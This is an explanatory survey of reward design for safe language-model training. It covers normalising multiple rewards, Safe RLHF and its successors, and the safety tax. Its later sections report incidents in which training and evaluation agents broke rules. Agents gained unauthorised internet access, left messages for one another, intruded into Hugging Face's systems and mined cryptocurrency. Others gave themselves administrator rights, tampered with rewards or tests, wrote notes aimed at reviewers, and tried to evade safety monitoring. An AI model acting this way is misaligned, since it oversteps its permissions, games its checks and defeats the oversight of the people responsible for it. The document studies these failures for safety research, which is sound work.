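Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately in *GDPO*, and give a further reason for it. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for being correct and one for good formatting. Under GRPO, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it leads by one point or two. With separate normalisation, it gets 0.71 for leading on one reward and 1.41 for leading on both. GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole training batch.

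The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.4% right after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and GDPO also produced fewer overlong answers. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy while GRPO reduced it.

Changing the weights sometimes had little effect. With a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Short answers were so easy to produce that the model gave them anyway. Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better, and changes in the weight then had predictable effects. Under GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

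Refusals, like short answers, are easy to learn, but a developer can't simply reward harmlessness only when the answer is helpful, because a justified refusal would then earn nothing unless the helpfulness score gives credit for refusing well.

Neither of these studies used safety rewards, and separate normalisation has a weakness that matters for safety. In a group of two responses, harmlessness scores of 0.98 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so a trivial difference can affect training as much as a grave one. A fixed scale for the whole dataset would avoid this. Ichihara and colleagues tried one, and it also stopped the model from exploiting the readability score, but its results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. However, they found that the right scale differed between datasets and that a mismatch made learning unstable.

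Rownak and colleagues, who trained the controller for a hybrid vehicle, did the opposite and applied the weights before normalising. This suits costs such as fuel and emissions, which have physical units, but a point on a reward model's scale reflects how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not how much harm an answer does. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalisation is still an implicit form of weighting, because it combines the rewards before the update, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other.

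### Switching between rewards and multiplying them

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model might confuse the two aims. Llama 2's training switched between their scores, R_h and R_s, which both run from 0 to 1:

R = R_s if the prompt carries a safety tag or R_s < 0.15; otherwise R = R_h.

The training then rescaled the result and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. An unsafe answer that scores above the threshold earns its full helpfulness reward if the prompt has no tag. For tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count at all, so a curt refusal earns as much as a useful answer that is equally safe.

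The switch can also reward an unsafe answer more than a safe one. Without a tag, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

OpenAI multiplies the two scores instead. Its earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. One such model, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an exercise, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the answer instead. For prompts related to safety, the reward is

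r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets s = 0, and a mild one gets a value in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by declining with clear reasons and useful alternatives. Some invented scores show how this works.

| Answer to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
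| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

An equally weighted sum would give the full instructions a score of 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, both at least half the maximum of 2. The product gives both a score close to zero. But it does not give safety strict priority, because the mild violation in the last row scores slightly higher than the safe answer above it.

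Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. One was trained to refuse unsafe requests, and the other was trained on the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. The second model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. It was about as safe as the first on benign and malicious requests, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activities. Human reviewers, who saw a separate sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the second model.

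GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Automatic graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe answers on biological topics, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the reward.

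The evidence on over-refusal is less direct, because Yuan and colleagues did not report how often each model refused harmless requests. They graded the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, with bare refusals at 1. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious requests and only slightly on benign ones, so most of the gain came from better replies to requests that the model should not fully satisfy. On 620 biology prompts, which included harmless questions that looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. This suggests less over-refusal, but the figure combines harmless and dangerous questions.

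Later work tries to improve refusals without changing when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### The share of safety tasks in Claude Mythos 5

AI agents are trained on many kinds of task, so the share of tasks that reward restraint also acts as a weight on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic explained how it chose this share for Claude Mythos 5, in a review prompted by incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

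Some of Anthropic's alignment tasks are ordinary tasks that its engineers have made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such tasks. The company doubted their quality, had little evidence that they would help, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier.

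Anthropic therefore trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as the final Mythos 5.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake. It no longer believes the tasks were a major cause of laziness, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5 being less well aligned than more recent models. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets information in whatever way justifies its actions. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, continued training it with more alignment tasks,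 and compared the result with the final model. An automatic grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

The score fell by 2.4 points with the extra tasks and by 1.1 without them. But Anthropic developed the extra tasks later, and they were a broader set than the few early tasks it had removed, so the experiment doesn't show how the rejected version would have scored. The experiment is good evidence that alignment tasks can reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence about the early tasks.

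Annoying behavior was also easier to notice than misconduct. Employees could see it in their daily work, whereas the worst misconduct appeared in a kind of situation Anthropic had never tested, a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

### Changing the balance after training

A developer who dislikes the balance may not have to train again. In Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, the researchers start from one base model and train four copies: one to be helpful, one unhelpful, one harmless and one harmful. The unhelpful and harmful copies use the same comparisons as the other two with the preferred answer reversed. Subtracting the parameters of each bad copy from those of its good counterpart gives two preference vectors, φ_helpful and φ_harmless. The final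 model's parameters are

θ = θ_base + a φ_helpful + b φ_harmless,

where a and b set the strength of each preference. Changing them takes seconds and no training.

An older method, Reward Soup, trains a separate model on each reward and averages the models' parameters. Liang and colleagues compared both methods with Safe RLHF, which adjusts its weight on harm during training. The table gives helpfulness first and harmlessness second, as scored by separate preference models. Higher scores are better. Both a and b are 1.

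| Method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 1.39, 3.59 | 2.00, 3.25 | 1.34, 2.47 |
| Merged weights (Reward Soup) | 0.46, 4.76 | 1.81, 5.57 | −1.81, 2.90 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.94, 5.04 | 1.58, 5.44 | −3.69, 1.69 |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model in all three cases, but merging weights always gave a more harmless one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the merged model scored about 0.2 points lower on helpfulness and 2.3 points higher on harmlessness, a tradeoff many developers would accept. Preference vectors beat Safe RLHF on both measures only with Mistral. Their main advantage is therefore that developers can adjust them, and Liang and colleagues report that the scores change smoothly with these adjustments.

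Combining the parameters of two models creates a new model, unlike choosing between them at random. Developers can't calculate how harmful the new model will be from the harmfulness of the originals, so they have to test each new setting for safety. The method also requires a deliberately harmful model, which needs protection. The harmlessness vector needs protection too, because anyone who obtains it could subtract it to make a model more harmful.

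### Whether safety training costs capability

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training an alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, with no tax if performance stays the same or improves.

Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the test gave no worked examples and did about the same when it did. The training also slightly improved the programming ability of large models that had already specialised in code, although a well-chosen prompt worked slightly better than the training.

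Results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are less encouraging. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested two kinds of safety data on such models, one with written reasoning and one with direct refusals. Both made the models safer but could reduce their reasoning accuracy. An earlier study had reported that safety data with written reasoning improved some reasoning scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in these experiments, greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability.

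These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Bai and colleagues, who compared their assistants with models trained only to predict text or code, so training on human preferences could also teach those models to follow instructions. The reasoning models had already been trained to solve difficult problems, and further training on different material could damage those skills.

Some of the tax may therefore come from forgetting rather than from a basic conflict between safety and ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence of the reverse problem, that training a model to reason can severely reduce its safety. It also describes reducing the tax by using safety examples with shorter reasoning or by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In an earlier comparison that the survey describes, merging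 models worked best, though a slight loss of ability remained.

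## Training a language model under a limit on harm

A developer who gives harmlessness a fixed weight cannot tell from that weight how much harm the finished model will do. The developer can instead set a limit on harm and have the training algorithm adjust the weight to meet it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach from constrained reinforcement learning to language models, and most later methods are attempts to fix a weakness in it.

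### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
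4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.

Crowdworkers who compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness don't have to make the difficult decision of which matters more. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Crowdworkers agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preferences also made the model more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate ones.

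The safety labels give the cost scale a meaningful zero. Training sets the probability that an answer is unsafe at 1/(1 + e^−c), where c is its cost, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of 2 means 88%. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to ensure for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ −d,

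where a higher d makes the limit stricter. The usual primal-dual update adjusts the weight on cost during training.

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each round used new answers, labels, and reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

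Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, the final model gained 364 points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. These results show that the whole procedure works on this model, but the gains came from the new prompts and labels as well as from the limit.

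A separate experiment compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still improved more. The best fixed weight may lie between those tested, for example between 2 and 5. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Safe RLHF avoids the need to search for a good weight than that no fixed weight could match it.

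### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Suppose a model gives three answers with costs of −3, −3 and +4. The average is about −0.7, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in three is harmful. The multiplier would even fall, because the average is below the limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

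Their method, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0). The three answers then have costs of 0, 0 and 4, and the average rises to 1.3. An average of such numbers can be zero only if no answer is harmful. In each batch, RePO trains the model on reward alone for harmless answers. For harmful ones it uses

(r − λc)/(1 + λ).

The penalty weight λ grows with the average excess, up to a ceiling, and never falls. The usual theory behind an ordinary multiplier would not apply here, because it assumes that some policy is strictly safe, with an average below zero. No policy can meet that condition once negative costs are counted as zero.

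Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method from Wachi, Tran and colleagues that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| Model | Method | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
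| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO's training used the same cost model that produced the first column of results, which gives it an advantage there. GPT-4 also rated RePO safest, on a largely different set of prompts. But it rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, so training moves the model toward the requirement that every answer be harmless without guaranteeing that the model meets it.

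### A safety test with a confidence level

Training estimates the average cost from a limited sample of answers, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set some prompts aside for a final test. The finished model answers them, and the test calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

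average + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. To make a pass more likely, training itself uses a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

Suppose one third of a model's answers are harmful, with a harm score of +4, and the rest are harmless, with a score of −3. The model passes a test if the upper bound on its average score, at 90% confidence, is no higher than zero. With 30 answers, the bound is about +0.1 and the model fails. With 3,000 answers, the bound is about −0.6 and the model passes, although 1,000 of the answers are harmful. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise, but harmless answers can still offset harmful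 ones.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model that exceeds the harm limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. An attacker who looks for unusual prompts breaks the second assumption.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model above the harm limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

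In another experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method and Safe RLHF both met average-cost limits of 0, −4 and −7. Only the new method met limits of −9 and −12, but each setting had just one run.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a changing multiplier is laborious to tune and that its theoretical guarantees apply only to an average over training. Nobody can usefully average the parameters of all the language models that training passes through. Their method keeps λ fixed and maximises

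J_r − λ max(0, J_c − d),

where J_r and J_c are the average reward and cost, and d is the limit. Below the limit there is no penalty at all.

The coffee robot shows how this differs from an ordinary fixed weight. If it runs the risky policy C with probability p and the safe policy A otherwise, its average reward is 2 + 8p and its average cost is 4p. With a limit of 2 and λ = 3, an ordinary weighted sum is highest at p = 0. The new score rises until p = 0.5, where the cost reaches the limit, and then falls. Any λ above 2 puts the new score's peak at the same p, so the developer doesn't need to find an exact weight.

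Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this score exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, this is because a larger excess would lower the score by more than any gain in reward could raise it. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment rather than from R_max, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how far the trained model might exceed the limit.

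The penalty also applies to the average cost, so three answers with costs of −3, −3 and +4 incur no penalty. Pandit and colleagues chose this because they expected a limit on every answer to make training brittle.

Human judges compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the new model 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The new model was also trained with a different cost model, so this result does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

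### The worst answers

Two models can have the same average cost even though one of them occasionally gives a disastrous answer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of the starting model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them at each percentile. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Training uses a looser requirement:

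average over q of w(q) max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) ≥ κ.

Here Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs of the starting and new models at percentile q, κ is the required improvement, and the weights w(q) determine which percentiles matter most.

The weights matter because the formula ignores percentiles where the new model is worse. Suppose three answers from the starting model have harm scores of −1, 0 and 4, and three from the new model have scores of −7, −6 and 5. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 4, even though the worst answer has become more harmful. With all the weight on the worst third, it gives zero. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that the new model not be worse at any percentile, which they say training typically comes close to achieving.

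They tested several sets of weights on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The cost model rated 55% of answers safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. Training with weights that counted only the highest costs, a measure called conditional value at risk, raised this to 97%. That version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, which was the purpose of the weights. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

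Two other choices of weights produced a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF. Equal weights produced 92% safe answers, and concentrating the weight on a single percentile produced 88%. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini rated the conditional-value-at-risk version higher in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF higher in 25%, with ties in the rest. This difference is small given the variation between training runs.

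### Avoiding the full training loop

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model, a copy of the starting model and repeated sampling. Several methods do without some of these.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, merge training on example answers with training on preferences. The model learns to reproduce good answers while its average helpfulness and harmlessness scores stay above chosen minimums. A logarithmic barrier replaces the learned multiplier. For one requirement, the weight on safety is

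μ / max(slack, μ²),

where slack is how far the average is inside the limit and μ shrinks during training. With μ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at a slack of 1, and 1 at a slack of 0.1. It reaches 10 when the slack is 0.01 or less, including when the model is over the limit. The penalty therefore starts before the model breaks the limit, and there is no multiplier step size to tune. The method doesn't need a copy of the starting model, but it still samples answers and limits only averages.

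On LLaMA-7B, both the barrier and learned multipliers met the requirements. When both minimum scores were 3, the barrier fitted the example answers slightly better, with an error of 0.814 against 0.822 for the learned multipliers. Both errors are close to the 0.805 of a model without requirements. The learned multipliers made the model exceed its requirements, which made it somewhat worse at the main task.

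SafeDPO removes sampling from training. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of existing answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a reward model. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from a strict safety requirement and derive an objective that they can train the model on directly. As *BSO* (2026) explains, SafeDPO swaps the preference whenever the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It can also add a margin that widens the gap between the two answers' likelihoods. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic, while Kim and colleagues report that it does not change the theoretical optimum.

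Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset with models of up to 13 billion parameters. In their conference poster, they report nearly 100% safety but say that this strictness makes the model more conservative.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc. Invented scores show how λ affects the choice.

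| Answer | Reward r | Cost c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| General safety advice | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2.8 | 7 |

To find λ, the method samples answers to a small set of prompts and estimates the average harm that different values would give. Raising λ never increases this estimate, so a simple search finds the lowest value that meets the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, that value was 0.6. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

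On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, learned reward and cost models rated the selected answers as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off. GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings, but its ratings of the selected answers barely changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The reward and cost models may also detect differences that matter little to a reader. The experiment didn't include the human ratings needed to test these explanations.

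### Errors in the cost model

All these methods depend on labels or learned costs that can be wrong. On Dai and colleagues' test data, a cost model trained on all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found much worse results on their prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model rated a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as harmful, apparently because of those words.

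Pandit and colleagues also collected the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of these. Pandit and colleagues' cost model marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The older cost model must therefore have marked at least 628 harmless answers as unsafe. The new model had an advantage because the researchers trained it on 2,500 labelled examples chosen to include jailbreaks and harmless uses of sensitive words.

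The older cost model learns from both comparisons and safety labels, which may explain some of its errors. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. When both answers in a comparison are harmless, training still raises the cost of the slightly less safe one, sometimes above zero, where it counts as harmful. Pandit and colleagues therefore train only on safety labels.

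The high-confidence method has the opposite problem, because Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so a model that added 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. An average cost below zero therefore has no fixed meaning, whatever the test's confidence level.

The evidence is also narrow relative to the number of papers. The experiments used open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and several studies relied on the same datasets or on cost models released with Safe RLHF. An error in these shared resources could affect all of those studies in the same way.

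### Harmful answers during training

The limits apply to the model at the end of training, and it can still write harmful answers before then. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, which the cost model needed as examples. In later rounds, they attacked the model to deliberately produce more harmful answers. Crowdworkers had to read these answers, and the researchers held regular meetings to reduce the workers' stress. They also published their training data, although they acknowledged that someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model.

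SafeDPO generates no new answers during training, although its dataset contains harmful answers that earlier models wrote. Generating several answers and selecting one moves the unsafe sampling to deployment, when the model may write harmful text for every question before the selection step discards it. This is acceptable only if writing an answer has no effect until someone reads it.

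## Training agents that can act on real systems

When a language model can run code and use other software, discarding a bad rollout doesn't undo the actions the model took. Tools also give the model more ways to cheat. An agent that can't finish a task may be able to take the answer from another computer, change the test that checks its work or ask another agent for help. The safety of training therefore depends heavily on what behavior the reward reinforces when the agent gets stuck.

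### Why impossible tasks teach cheating

Suppose a task is impossible because a file is missing, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts, and training uses GRPO, which compares each reward with the group average. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect. If one attempt steals the answer, it gets an advantage of about 2.6. The other seven get about −0.4, even if they report the missing file. The update makes stealing more likely and honest reports less likely.

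Developers can't solve this by training agents to give up easily, because hard problems take persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, not training, the model was told to post a result only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up when they faced such restrictions. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

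### Probing and messages in OpenAI's training runs

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, describes what went wrong. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet.

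Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

Some agents earned reward by breaking rules. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which its interface couldn't set. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also earned a reward.

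OpenAI later used automated monitors to review the models' actions and their written chain of thought. It reports that out-of-bounds probing became more common over the course of one training run, which contributed to the model behind most of the later intrusion. The overall rate of unauthorised communication in that run stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the agents began communicating this way by generalising from tasks in which they had an official tool for working together.

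These training findings come from OpenAI alone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rising rates are consistent with OpenAI's explanation that rewards reinforced the behaviour, but they don't prove it, because the model's abilities also changed during training.

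### The intrusion during evaluations

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened in July during cybersecurity evaluations, not training. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents regained internet access, built a new message board and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test.

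The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

The intrusion happened during evaluations, but training may have been part of the cause. The main model had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks cheating that was reinforced in training may have contributed. The missing safeguards also mattered. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products.

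### Cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent

OpenAI's agents mostly broke rules to finish their tasks, but *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes harmful actions that the tasks did not need. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the company's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred in several runs and coincided with rollouts in which the agent called tools and ran code.

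The logs showed that the agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had started both actions itself, without being prompted to do so.

*Let It Flow* describes these actions as side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. The matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they can't show why it acted this way. Alibaba's team responded by adding hazards to ordinary tasks, such as a coding task that could lead the agent to change protected system files, and then training the agent on example rollouts that avoided those hazards.

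### Faulty environments at Anthropic

A training environment combines a task, the tools for it and a way to grade the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several attempts to keep models from learning bad habits in faulty environments. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

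By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During this freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. The checks still missed some faults. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

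Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training transcripts, and found four such incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations, and no others of similar severity.

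### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic wanted to see what its checks might be preventing, so it trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked the systems of the developer and outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

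Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to more serious misconduct. But another language model simulated the results of every tool call in these tests, so no real system was at risk, and the model might act differently on a real one. The misconduct was also limited, since the model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a way to earn reward through misconduct.

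The experiment does not establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspected in August that faulty environments had contributed. Its later investigation of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 found no definitive root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on.

### How few bad tasks are enough

A normal training mix contains a much smaller share of exploitable tasks than this experiment did. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested mixtures that included tasks an agent could complete within the rules but that gave more reward if it broke them. In one, the agent could do extra work by using an outside service beyond its authorised allowance. When a quarter of the training tasks were of this kind, a model with 4 billion parameters broke the rules for the extra reward in 97.9% of attempts after 128 updates.

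The extra work in this task was real, so an accurate measure of output would not have revealed the problem. In a software repair task, by contrast, the model's reported scores rose while it repaired less.

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from any rollout that broke a rule. For an ideal learner, following the rules becomes the best choice when

λ > V_violation − V_permitted,

where the two values are the highest rewards available with and without a violation. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed during the work, the share that the model completed without a violation rose from 53.1% to 89.1%. Both versions of the model completed all the real work.

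Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break rules only partly removed the behavior. The penalty is also the same whether a rollout contains one violation or ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule is not penalized further for breaking another.

### Risky code during training

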